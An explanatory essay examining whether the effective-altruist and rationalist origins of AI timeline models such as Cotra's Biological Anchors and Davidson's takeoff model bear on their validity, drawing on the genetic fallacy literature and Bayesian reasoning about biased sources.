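# Whether the community origin of an AI timeline model bears on its validity

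## The models, their makers and the dispute

An AI timeline model is an explicit calculation of a probability distribution over when some level of AI will arrive. The level is usually transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The best-known model is Biological Anchors, a report Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Tom Davidson, who also worked there, built on it in a 2023 model. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count both models among those that shape expectations about AI in research, industry and government.

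Both models come from the effective altruist and rationalist communities, which overlap and which worried about advanced AI long before most people did. Some critics discount the models because of this origin. Defenders answer that this is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from.

### How Biological Anchors works

Cotra asked in which year an AI project could first afford the computation to train one transformative model, which is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. Computation is measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations, elementary pieces of arithmetic), so her question becomes a comparison of how much computation the training would take with how much somebody could buy. The comparison has four steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological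 Anchors*, both published walkthroughs in 2022.

The first step is to estimate how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra took the computation that "trained" the brain as her guide. Nobody knows what should count as that training, which might be a single childhood or the whole of evolution. The brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and growing up takes about 10⁹ seconds, so a childhood takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, with about 10²⁰ of them alive at any moment. If each computes about as much as a nematode worm (10⁵ FLOP per second), evolution took about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ times as much as a childhood.

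Between these extremes lie three estimates that start from present-day neural networks. Cotra supposed that a transformative model would have to run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the brain's rate, because it would be less efficient than nature. Such a network would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. (GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had about 10¹¹.) She estimated the compute needed for training from scaling laws, which relate a network's size to the data it needs, but the result also depends on an unknown called the effective horizon length. This is roughly how much experience the system needs before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. It is about a second for playing a slot machine and may be years for starting a company. The three estimates use a short, a medium and a long horizon. Cotra also tried a genome anchor,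 which keeps the brain's processing rate but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

The second step is to weight the anchors by plausibility. The table gives the medians that Epoch AI reports after Cotra's adjustments, some of which were large. For instance, she raised the lifetime anchor to about 10²⁸, partly because the unadjusted figure implied that the systems of 2020 were already close to transformative, which they plainly weren't.

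| Anchor | Where the estimate comes from | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within minutes | 10³² | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale processing, genome-sized parameter count | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
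| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback over weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 20% or 15% |
| Evolution | All animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15 per cent and the long one 20, while Alexander gives the short one 20 and the long one 15. The weights add up to 90 per cent, and Cotra kept the last 10 for the possibility that every anchor is much too low. These weights are judgement parameters, which an author sets by opinion because no data determine them, and a good part of the later dispute is about them.

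In step three, Cotra projected affordable effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. Cotra projected that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

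Step four is to find the date when the two amounts meet. A simplified example uses the genome anchor's median, 10³³ FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the training run would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, many times more money than exists. If the price of computation and the amount required each halve every two and a half years, each halves eight times by 2040. Together these cut the cost by a factor of about 65,000, to roughly $150 billion. A budget that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches about $180 billion in 2040, so the two amounts meet just before then.

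Cotra did this with whole distributions in place of single numbers. According to Epoch AI, the result was a probability of about 8 per cent that transformative AI arrives before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The midpoint fell in 2052, and she rounded it to 2050 so as not to suggest more precision than she had. She also warned about the structure. The model probably overstates the chance of very early dates, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and understates the chance of arrival by later ones, because by then researchers may have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020. (The worst error turned out to lie elsewhere, in a rate of algorithmic progress that was far too low.)

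### What Davidson added

In step three of Cotra's calculation, better AI doesn't make chips or algorithms improve any faster. Davidson added that feedback in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), written as part of his work for Open Philanthropy. In his compute-centric model, growth in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) drives AI progress. He mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. According to Open Philanthropy's abstract, he began by estimating how much more effective compute the second kind of system needs than the first. The rest of the model calculates how quickly the world crosses that gap when each advance lets AI do more of the research needed for the next.

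In a review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts Davidson's central estimate at about three years from 20 to 100 per cent, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. According to Alexander's 2026 retrospective on the same blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the loop also moves the median arrival date ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043.

This extra realism depends on how readily AI can replace human researchers and where that replacement stops, neither of which anyone has measured. Sarma and colleagues judge these inputs to be about as uncertain as Cotra's and say that they dominate the output. Epoch AI, which coded Davidson's model and ran his simulations, has a website called *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* where anyone can enter other values and see how the dates change.

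### Who built the models and who paid

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and explicit calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The rationalist community is a looser network around the discussion site LessWrong and blogs such as Astral Codex Ten. Its members try to put explicit probabilities on their beliefs and to correct for known biases in human reasoning. Many people belong to both communities, and the danger from advanced AI has been a leading concern in both for years.

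Open Philanthropy is a large funder close to both communities, and Alexander calls it an effective altruist foundation. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, it has directed more than $4 billion to global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community itself. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and said its mission was unchanged (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

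The people involved in Biological Anchors had close ties. Open Philanthropy asked Cotra for the report, and its conclusions were likely to affect millions of dollars in grants. Her fiancé at the time, Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI and ran a nonprofit on AI alignment, helped her with it. Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy analyst, supplied the estimate of the brain's processing rate. Cotra then released the work on LessWrong as a *Draft report on AI timelines* and asked for feedback from "this community". She warned that many of the inputs weren't pinned down, that there might well be errors, and that the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. One reader replied that it was the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and that everybody's timelines should derive from some variation on it. The reader compared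 it to a proper climate model and said other forecasters had merely extended a line.

The funder, the author, her helpers and the first reviewers all came from much the same circle. Members of that circle still disagreed about Cotra's method and about when AI would arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, rejected her whole method in a long essay and expected AI sooner than she did. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger whose objections Alexander takes seriously, argued that the model's elaborate structure mostly amounted to an assumption that Moore's Law (the long-running fall in the cost of computing) would continue.

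### The case for discounting and the case against

Dismissals of AI forecasts based on the forecasters' motives are easy to find but harder to attribute to particular critics. Alexander ends his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten with a list of "bad critiques" that he says everyone who makes such forecasts receives. Some accuse forecasters of trying to build hype or scare people. Others accuse them of placing artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly human-level ability across the board) so late that nobody can check the prediction, or early enough that they personally will live forever. Another critique, that probabilities are meaningless and only hide ignorance, is at least partly an objection to method. Alexander names nobody who made these charges, and he is himself involved in the dispute, having co-written *AI 2027*, a forecast from the same circle that describes AGI arriving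 within a few years. His list is good evidence of how the dispute feels to the forecasts' defenders, but not of how often critics argue this way.

Named critics who dismiss Biological Anchors in print solely because of its author's community membership are hard to find. The nearest case, though it never mentions Biological Anchors, is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp of the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch. They write that effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions) draw outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and ideology. They trace the flow of money and personnel from Open Philanthropy into American AI policy, and remark that the risks emphasised in longtermist ethics conveniently threaten no one's current business model. These are arguments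 from origins and interests, but most of the paper is about substance. Müller and Spielkamp object that AGI forecasts turn experts' personal judgements into numbers that look like measured frequencies, and that the arrival of AGI starts as a speculative assumption and becomes a fixed premise of policy. Either objection could be true or false of a model regardless of who paid for it.

The more careful argument for discounting these models is that their makers may be biased without acting in bad faith. People who expect AI to change everything soon are more likely to join these communities, take a job forecasting AI and get a grant for it. When they have to choose a number that no data settle, their expectations may influence it, and colleagues with the same expectations may not notice. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point when they warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share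 social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. They add that no one has systematically replicated or stress-tested either Cotra's model or Davidson's. Their RAND team is outside the two communities but not far outside, since it thanks Cotra for feedback, along with the well-known sceptic Arvind Narayanan. Their warning is also a judgement rather than a measurement, and language models largely drafted the text, which the human researchers checked and revised.

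Defenders have several replies, the bluntest being that the criticism is a fallacy. The models are public, so a critic who suspects a number can identify it and say what it should be, and Cotra pointed out her weakest estimates herself. Defenders also argue that people outside these communities are biased too, because they have strong reasons to expect nothing unusual, including the fear of sounding like cranks and the comfort of a sober tone. Correcting only for the enthusiasts' bias therefore favours the sceptics, and it may be better to debate the models' assumptions about brains and chips.

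That last reply has some force, but it is hard to apply for readers who can't judge the claims about brains and chips themselves, so they will look for other clues. Alexander gave them one in 2022, when he told readers who care whether an effort is "establishment" or "contrarian" that Biological Anchors was probably more establishment, though he noted that not everyone involved had formal training in machine learning. This is also genetic reasoning, an argument for or against a belief based on who formed it or how, and here it favours the model.

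### Three things "validity" can mean

Some of the quarrel goes away once it is clear what the origin of a model is supposed to undermine.

"Validity" may mean that the conclusion follows from the inputs. Cotra published her model as a Python notebook and a spreadsheet, so anyone can check whether her anchors, weights and trends give 2052. In his 2022 walkthrough on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander changed the weights, cut the ceiling on spending from 1 per cent of GDP to 0.1 per cent, lowered the rate of economic growth and changed the halving times for prices and algorithms. The median moved to about 2065. A friend or a critic of Cotra who entered the same values would have got the same result.

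Validity may also mean that the model's structure and inputs fit the world. That depends on whether computation is what holds AI back, whether the total computation done by every nematode that ever lived has any bearing on a training run, and whether the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years or much faster. The answers depend on brains, chips and the progress of research, and would be the same whoever had commissioned the report, so neither a spreadsheet nor a list of donors can settle them.

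"Valid" may also mean that the result deserves credence, and an outsider must then judge how much to give it. The outsider might be a civil servant or a student choosing a career, who needs a view on the date but lacks the time and training to check the model's inputs. For this person the model's origin can matter. Cotra had to choose weights, horizons and a rate of algorithmic progress without enough data to settle them, and an author with other expectations might have chosen differently. If authors with a certain background tend to err in a certain direction, their background is evidence about the inputs, and therefore about how far to trust the resulting date.

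Defenders of Cotra's model are right that her employer cannot make its arithmetic wrong or its fit worse. Critics may also be right that her employer is a reason for caution about how much credence to give the model. These positions contradict each other only when critics claim that the model is wrong because of who made it.

### How much a source's interest is worth

Probability theory has a standard way to say how much caution a source deserves. It starts from a prior probability, which is how likely someone takes a claim to be before a particular piece of evidence comes in. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With probabilities written as odds, one multiplication does the rest:

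new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that one in three restaurants is good, so the odds that a randomly chosen one is good are 1 to 2. A colleague recommends one. If she recommends 80 per cent of the good restaurants she tries and 20 per cent of the bad ones, her recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 4 to 2, and the chance that the restaurant is good rises from 33 per cent to 67. Now suppose that the colleague's sister owns the restaurant, and that the colleague would recommend it 95 per cent of the time if it were good and 90 per cent of the time if it were bad. The likelihood ratio is then barely above 1, and her recommendation raises the chance that the restaurant is good to only about 35 per cent.

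The sister's connection makes the recommendation nearly worthless as evidence, though it doesn't make the food any worse, so it is sensible to fall back on what one already knew about restaurants in that town. Priors matter as well. In a town where only one place in ten is good, even a recommendation from the colleague with no family in the trade raises the chance that the restaurant is good to just 31 per cent. Two people with different priors can take the same recommendation equally seriously and still disagree about where to eat, and much of the disagreement over AI timelines may arise in the same way.

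In place of the recommendation, consider a model whose median is 2050 and the claim that transformative AI will arrive around then. The critic's suspicion is then about how likely authors from this community were to publish that date if it is right, compared with how likely they were to publish it if it is wrong. If they would have chosen a date near mid-century whatever the facts were, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the model should hardly change anyone's view. The motives on Alexander's list are too flexible to show this. Forecasters who want to avoid being checked would publish late dates and forecasters who hope to live forever would publish early ones, so a critic who can pick the motive after seeing the date can explain away any date.

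Even a ratio of exactly 1 would leave the outsider's prior unchanged and give no reason to think AI will come earlier or later than the model predicts. The model would be evidence against its own date only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that authors like these publish a date of 2050 more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

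## When reasoning from origins is a fallacy

A critic cannot conclude from who made a model that its date is wrong unless claims are less likely to be true when those people assert them. Philosophers reached a similar result when asking what is wrong with judging ideas by their origins.

### Discovery and justification

The "genetic" in "genetic fallacy" refers to genesis, not genes. Philosophers often credit the term to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, whose logic textbook came out in 1934, but the philosopher Mortimer Adler had already objected to a "fallacy of genetic interpretation" in a 1926 book review. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates the term only to "probably" the 1920s or 1930s. Cohen and Nagel meant something narrower than most people mean today. As Ward (2010) quotes them in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, the mistake is to suppose that the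 history of a science, an art or a social institution can replace a logical analysis of its structure. Nagel still saw value in such histories. In *Nagel's Lectures on Dewey's Logic*, he remarks that critics had reproached the philosopher John Dewey for confusing genesis with validity, but that much can still be said for Dewey's approach as a fruitful method.

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach is most often linked to the terms that later writers use. In a 1938 book, he separated the context of discovery, which is how somebody came to have an idea, from the context of justification, which is the evidence and argument for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces the separation back to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell wrote that every discovery begins with a "happy thought" that no rule can produce. Ward passes on the philosopher Ronald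 Giere's suggestion that the distinction also had a political point for Reichenbach. It implied that whether a scientist was Jewish had no bearing on whether the scientist's hypothesis was any good, which left no basis for distinguishing "Jewish" from "Aryan" science.

The standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. The dream gave him an idea to test, but on its own it was little reason to believe in the ring. Chemists believe in it now because of a large body of experimental evidence. Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *The Genetic Fallacy* that this evidence would be just as good if the idea had come from random computer images or a fraudulent spiritualist.

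### Reliable, unreliable and anti-reliable sources

Klement, a philosopher who teaches logic, warns his students against the fallacy. He writes that whether the cat is on the mat depends on the cat and the mat, not on whether the person who believes it is a priest or a convict. But he also sets out several forms of argument in which the origin of a belief is a good reason for a conclusion about its truth.

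The most useful form of reasoning from origins concludes that a belief is probably true from two premises: the belief came from a certain process, and that process produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. For example, someone with good eyesight who looks at a cat from a few feet away in daylight is almost always right about where it is, so learning that a belief arose this way is a reason to accept it.

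A matching argument leads to a negative conclusion, but it needs a much stranger premise. The process has to be anti-reliable, which means that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks that such processes are rare. His examples are teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and people who trust an astrologer's very detailed predictions. (Most astrologers are too vague for this, he adds, because "a new love will enter your life" can come true in so many ways.)

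Most of the processes that people complain about are merely unreliable, meaning that their results have little connection with the truth in either direction. Klement's model case is the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right about half the time. Suppose a claim starts with a 50 per cent chance of being true. An endorsement from a source that is right 90 per cent of the time raises that chance to 90 per cent, and an endorsement from a source that is right 10 per cent of the time lowers it to 10 per cent. An endorsement from the eight-ball leaves it at 50 per cent.

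The discovery removes support for anyone who believed the claim because of the eight-ball, but it doesn't supply any evidence against it. Similarly, in Klement's political example, a politician adopts a position on gun control because she learns from a study that she can't win otherwise. Her motive gives voters no reason to think the position is right or wrong.

Dates complicate this because a question about when something will happen has many possible answers, so a random answer is usually wrong. Suppose a source picks one of the next ten decades at random. It will be wrong nine times out of ten, which makes it anti-reliable on Klement's definition, and his scheme permits the conclusion that its answer is probably false. But the draw is no evidence against that answer, because someone who thought all ten decades equally likely would give the chosen decade a 10 per cent chance both before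 and after the draw.

The source's answer would be evidence against itself only if the source named the right decade less often than random guessing would. If it named the right decade only 2 per cent of the time and spread its other answers evenly over the nine wrong ones, its endorsement of a decade would cut that decade's probability from 10 per cent to 2.

Klement has another scheme that suits forecasts better. In simple cases, a fact causes the belief in it, as when someone believes a cat is on the mat because they see it there. The arrival of transformative AI lies in the future, so it can't have caused anyone's belief about it. But a belief can also come from some other fact that makes it likely to be true, and sound forecasts arise this way. The date in Biological Anchors comes partly from measurements of what computation costs and partly from Cotra's opinion about how much weight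 each of her estimates deserves. A critic who calls the whole forecast a product of its community hasn't found out which parts are.

Reasoning from origins is most defensible when it answers other reasoning from origins. People often defend a belief by arguing that its truth best explains why so many thoughtful people hold it. Klement observes that a critic can then offer a better explanation, such as wishful thinking or pressure to conform, without committing a fallacy. If someone argues that AI must be near because so many clever people at LessWrong think so, a critic can fairly reply that those people read the same posts and socialize together. The reply defeats that argument for short timelines but does not settle when AI will arrive.

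### How much other evidence there is

Yudkowsky's essay on the genetic fallacy comes from one of the communities whose models are in dispute, but it is less protective of them than one might expect. He begins by finding the idea of the fallacy odd, because the causes of a belief determine whether it is reliable. For example, people who cannot work out a chess position trust a chess computer's recommended move because they know how the program searches for moves.

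His answer is that a belief may have gained or lost support since it was formed. It should now be judged on everything known for and against it, of which its original cause is at most one part. On his account, the fallacy is to present a belief's origin as settling the issue when other justifications exist. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who commented on the essay, proposed the name "genetic heuristic" for the legitimate use of an origin as a clue.

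Yudkowsky thinks that people need this heuristic more than ideal reasoners would. People change their minds less than they think, and once they have absorbed an idea they find support for it everywhere. When they learn that an important source was bad, he advises them to doubt everything that grew from it, and to be extremely suspicious if all of it still seems right. But he says they shouldn't conclude that the ideas are false, because a bad source isn't reliably wrong. He also warns readers to be suspicious of attacks on the origins of beliefs they dislike, and says that technical arguments take priority where they exist. On this view, someone who distrusts the communities behind the timeline models should examine Cotra's spreadsheet before considering her social ties.

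Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, is more hostile to the concept of a genetic fallacy in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He accepts that some arguments from origins are hopeless. By his account, Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this to argue against bans elsewhere. The argument fails because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Likewise, someone who has the proof that there is no largest prime number can ignore that they learned it while drunk.

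Most beliefs do not have support of that quality, and here Boudry thinks talk of a fallacy misleads people. At a Ouija séance, the participants rest their hands on a cup that slides from letter to letter and spells out messages, apparently from the dead. Psychologists explain the movement by tiny muscle actions that the participants don't notice. Boudry asks whether anyone would seriously maintain that the existence of the spirits is as likely after this explanation as before. He grants that the explanation doesn't logically rule them out, but no argument from origins is deductively valid, and he thinks logicians care too much about that. In his view, a believer can call the history of the belief irrelevant only with a "rock-solid independent justification".

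The Ouija explanation is so damaging because the moving cup was the only evidence for the spirits. Without that evidence, the belief returns to the probability it had before the séance, which for most people was tiny. The eight-ball example works the same way, except that its claim was more likely to begin with. A commenter on Boudry's post made a related complaint, that he conflates whether it is reasonable to weigh probabilities by a source's bias (it is) with whether the bias proves the claim false (it doesn't).

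Intuition can easily go wrong here, as Ward shows by adapting another of Boudry's examples. Boudry imagines a friend who says the CIA is tapping his phone. Nobody would take this suspicion seriously after learning that the friend suffers from delusions of persecution. Ward instead imagines a man with paranoid schizophrenia who believes that somebody is monitoring everything he does. If people who care about him know of his illness, they may well be keeping an eye on him, so the illness that seems to discredit his belief also makes it more likely to be true. Ward adds that the argument against the belief would be stronger if the man had no close friends and few people took an interest in him. How strongly a belief's origin counts as evidence therefore depends on the person's circumstances, not just on whether he is paranoid.

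A timeline model falls between the smoking ban and the Ouija board. A reader can look up the price of computation without knowing anything about Cotra, but the main reason to accept her 10 per cent weight on the evolution anchor, rather than 5 or 20, is that she thought it about right. Boudry's standard is too strict for inputs in between, since evidence that falls short of rock-solid still reduces how much the origin matters. Applied to one input at a time, though, his point and Yudkowsky's both imply paying more attention to who chose a number when it has less other support.

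### Two arguments against a timeline model

Critics rarely write out the argument from a model's makers in full. In its strong form it might go like this:

1. The people who built the model already expected transformative AI soon.
2. That expectation determined the model's date.
3. Dates that people arrive at in this way are usually wrong.
4. So the model's date is wrong.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because someone can belong to a community that worries about AI without expecting it soon, and members of this one disagreed about the date. A critic would need to know what Cotra expected before she began, and to decide whether a median around 2050 counts as "soon".

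The second premise is true only if the date would have come out much the same whatever the data had been. Cotra's opinions did influence the date, but she made it later when she raised the lifetime anchor, and someone eager for an early date would have done the opposite. A critic could answer that she was protecting the model's credibility, but that motive, too, is chosen after the fact.

The argument then depends on the third premise, the claim of anti-reliability. Ward gives the example of a man who believes that the cube root of 27 is 3 only because of a childhood head injury. Somebody could "refute" him by adding the premise that all beliefs caused by childhood head injuries are false. The argument would then be valid, but the added premise is false, because the cube root of 27 is 3. Changing "all" to "most" avoids the counterexample, but finding out whether most such beliefs are false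 would take a difficult empirical study. Similarly, a critic who says that the source of a timeline model is usually wrong needs a record of past forecasts, which the makers' membership of a community doesn't provide.

Even a good record of a group's past errors would not be enough to correct its forecasts unless it showed whether they tend to be too early or too late. If the group's dates are usually too late, a reader who moved them later would make them worse.

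The weak form asks for less:

1. The model depends on inputs that no data settle, and its makers chose them.
2. People who choose such inputs tend to favour values that fit what they already expect.
3. The makers shared expectations about AI, and nobody without those expectations has thoroughly tested their choices.
4. So the model's date deserves less trust until somebody does.

Cotra would grant the first premise, since she warned that many of her inputs were not pinned down. The second is a plausible general claim about people, but how much trust to withdraw depends heavily on how strong the tendency is. The tendency doesn't require dishonesty. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes a drug company scientist who works hard and honestly to find out whether a new drug has one particular side effect, because that is the one most likely to stop the drug. The drug turns out not to have it,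 but nobody has thought much about other side effects. The research therefore deserves less weight than an independent test would, even though every result in it is genuine.

The third premise is partly true. Sarma and colleagues complained of a lack of systematic testing, but some members of the community whose expectations differed from Cotra's attacked her model publicly and at length. A critic who treats the community as having one shared opinion underestimates how much testing there has been.

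If the premises hold, the conclusion follows to some degree. Ward defends this kind of argument as a "modest" genealogical critique. A genealogical critique attacks a belief through its history, and the modest kind targets a premise that somebody has accepted without good reason. It concludes that the belief is less justified than the believer supposes. The believer can answer by showing that the premise is true or by replacing it with a better one. Once a reader has checked an input in this way, they can learn little more about it from the author's expectations. Until then, the right response to the weak form is to move from the model's date towards whatever date one would have believed without the model, which will be later for some people and earlier for others.

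### A psychological explanation of short timelines

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post by a member since 2011 known as Val, makes an argument of this type from inside the community. It proposes that if the world in 2028 looks basically as it did in 2025, members should pause and reconsider their focus on doom. Val's parents had lived through warnings that the air would become unbreathable and that population collapse would destroy civilisation, and they met each new alarm with "this again". His father's theory was that people project their fear of death onto the world.

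Val's own suggestion is that many very clever people may carry distress from so early in infancy that they have no words or memories for it, and that this distress affects how they see the whole world. In Val's account, describing a horrifying future is a way of crying out. When such people meet, they confirm one another's horror, which feels a little like comfort but never quite relieves the distress, so their descriptions get worse.

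He isn't sure that anything like this is happening. He thinks the danger from AI is a real concern, and he had preordered a book about it. He also accepts that people with this distress can point to real problems. He concedes that if his explanation is wrong, that might be hard to prove, so people who are confident in their view of AI could reasonably ignore the explanation.

One reader replied that the trauma explanation was too much like Bulverism. C. S. Lewis coined that word in the 1940s for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining why he came to believe it. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied that his father only said so because he was a man, and Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anyone again. Lewis contrasts this with the case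 of a man who believes he has a large bank balance. Anyone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the accounts first. The man's psychology is relevant only if the sum is wrong, when it may help to explain the mistake.

The reader who raised this objection doubted short timelines and expected 2028 to look mostly like 2025, partly because a technique that plays a part in *AI 2027* seemed likely to need years of changes to how AI models are built. That argument is about the accounts themselves. It may be wrong, but engineers can examine it without knowing anything about the scenario authors' childhoods.

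Val answered that he hadn't meant to declare anyone wrong. He hoped both sides could say in advance what they would expect to see if he was roughly right and if he was simply wrong, and then check. His post is better than ordinary Bulverism because it proposes a test, which Bulver never does. The test doesn't wholly clear him, because his explanation also implies that the people affected can't see the problem from the inside. Another reader found this the more troubling feature. It casts doubt on a group's ability to judge its argument as well as on the argument itself, so any defence the group offers counts as a further symptom.

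The test Val proposed was also flawed, because an uneventful 2028 would do little to show whether people with short timelines were thinking clearly. A commenter pointed out that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. They would more or less expect an uneventful 2028 if they were thinking clearly, and Val would expect the same if they were not. Val accepted that he had misjudged when the forecasts could fail.

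Val's question about motive got a quicker answer. He had wondered whether *AI 2027* presented a sincere timeline or used a near date to frighten people. One co-author replied that he had believed the timeline was that short, and that his estimate was now about a year later, with a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2028. Readers can doubt his word, but his reply does address Val's question. It has no bearing on whether the estimate is right.

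One reader proposed a more promising test, which was to see whether the community's effort goes to what is frightening or to what is useful. The reader thought the question of when AGI will arrive is gripping but matters more to people's feelings than to any practical plan, and that the reverse is true of technical work on what goes on inside AI models. If the community puts far more effort into dates than their practical importance justifies, that supports Val, while a great deal of effort on the technical work counts against him. The reader's impression, which nobody in the exchange checked by counting anything, was that Val was right about one group of people, probably the majority, and wrong about another. The test also concerns only what people pay attention to, and a group could be unhealthily absorbed in the date of AGI and still predict it correctly.

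Another commenter asked what would follow if the people behind *AI 2027* had never heard of LessWrong. Someone replied that this might change little, because a community that picked out an outsider's forecast and spread it would still fit Val's pattern. The commenter granted that, but had been asking why the authors made these predictions. If an outsider called Jane McKindaNormal had written *AI 2027* alone and all her predictions failed, the commenter would not blame a pattern of trauma among LessWrong users. Her errors might have a personal explanation, but hard-to-test ideas about her upbringing would be a poor place to start.

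Why someone makes a prediction and why it becomes famous are different questions. If fear decides which forecasts spread, a person who hears only the famous ones will get a distorted picture of what forecasters believe. Despite this selection effect, each famous forecast may still be sound or unsound for reasons of its own.

We can also test the strong argument by supposing that Jane had published the same scenario, word for word. Its predictions would come true or fail on the same days, so an objection that disappears when her name is on the cover isn't an objection to the predictions. The weak argument holds up better under this test, because a reader who can't check the reasoning does learn something from the name. An outsider who reached the same date independently would provide separate evidence, whereas another member of the same circle might only be repeating what the first member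 said.

### Sceptics have origins too

Lewis thought the real danger of Bulverism was that both sides could use it, until nobody trusted reasoning at all. It would be easy to use against Val, whose post describes his own experience of burnout and the fading of the hopes that filled the community when he joined. A believer in short timelines could say that Val is tired and disappointed and has found a theory that lets him rest. That explanation is about as plausible as Val's own, but it isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive.

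The same goes for outside critics, who fear sounding like cranks. The strong form of this argument is that AI must be near because those who deny it are protecting their reputations. It needs the same missing premise, that people with such motives are wrong more often than chance. But if a sceptic cites the number of respectable experts who expect nothing unusual, a believer may fairly ask how many of them were afraid of ridicule, just as the sceptic may ask about the parties at LessWrong.

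The weak form applies to sceptics too, sometimes more strongly. Anyone who rejects Cotra's weights but still wants a date from her method has to choose other weights, and that person has expectations too. Many sceptics offer no calculation. Some of them give a reason that others can examine, such as that predictions of sudden economic upheaval have usually failed, and that reason deserves an answer on its merits. But when someone has only a strong feeling that nothing much will happen, there is no reasoning to check, and most of the available evidence about whether to trust the feeling is where it came from. By Boudry's own standard, the hunch is then more open to questions about its origins than Cotra's published model is.

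## When reading a model makes its author irrelevant

How much a source's background should count depends on what else the reader knows. Many people first see a timeline model in a headline that gives a date and the name of the group behind it, so they have to judge the model mostly by the group. Someone who has worked through the calculation may no longer need to consider who made it.

### A source that leans one way

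Suppose a group of forecasters reports either that AI will transform the economy "soon", meaning within 20 years, or that it will do so "late". The group leans towards "soon". It reports "soon" 90 per cent of the time when the transformation is near and 60 per cent of the time when it is not. A report of "soon" is therefore 1.5 times as probable if the transformation is near (0.9 divided by 0.6). For a reader who initially thinks the two outcomes equally likely, that report moves the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, which raises the probability that the transformation is near from 50 to 60 per cent.

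Now suppose the group reports "late". It does this 40 per cent of the time when AI is not near and 10 per cent of the time when it is, a ratio of 4, so the report raises the probability that AI is not near from 50 per cent to 80 per cent.

The leaning makes a "soon" report weaker evidence, but it is still evidence for "soon". A reader who hears "soon" and moves towards "late", on the grounds that those people would say that, is moving the wrong way. The leaning also makes a "late" report stronger evidence than a "soon" report, so a reader who knows about the leaning has no reason to expect the group to move them towards "soon" on average. If the reader starts at even odds, the group will report "soon" three times in four and move the reader 10 points towards "soon", and report "late" one time in four and move the reader 30 points towards "late".

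These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such rates for the makers of timeline models. It also isn't obvious whether Biological Anchors was an "early" or a "late" report. Its median of around 2050 was early to people who expected nothing unusual, but later than Yudkowsky expected. Readers who think Cotra's circle leaned towards the 2030s should treat her date as closer to a "late" report, and so give it more weight.

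Readers usually have to judge a source's reliability and its claim together. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed how to do both in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In their simplest model, a source either always reports the truth or answers at random, saying yes with a fixed probability. The invented group fits this model if it has a 30 per cent chance of being reliable and, when unreliable, says "soon" six times in seven whatever the facts. A "soon" report then lowers the chance that the group is reliable from 30 per cent to 20, because an unreliable group would probably have said the same. A "late" report raises it from 30 per cent to 60.

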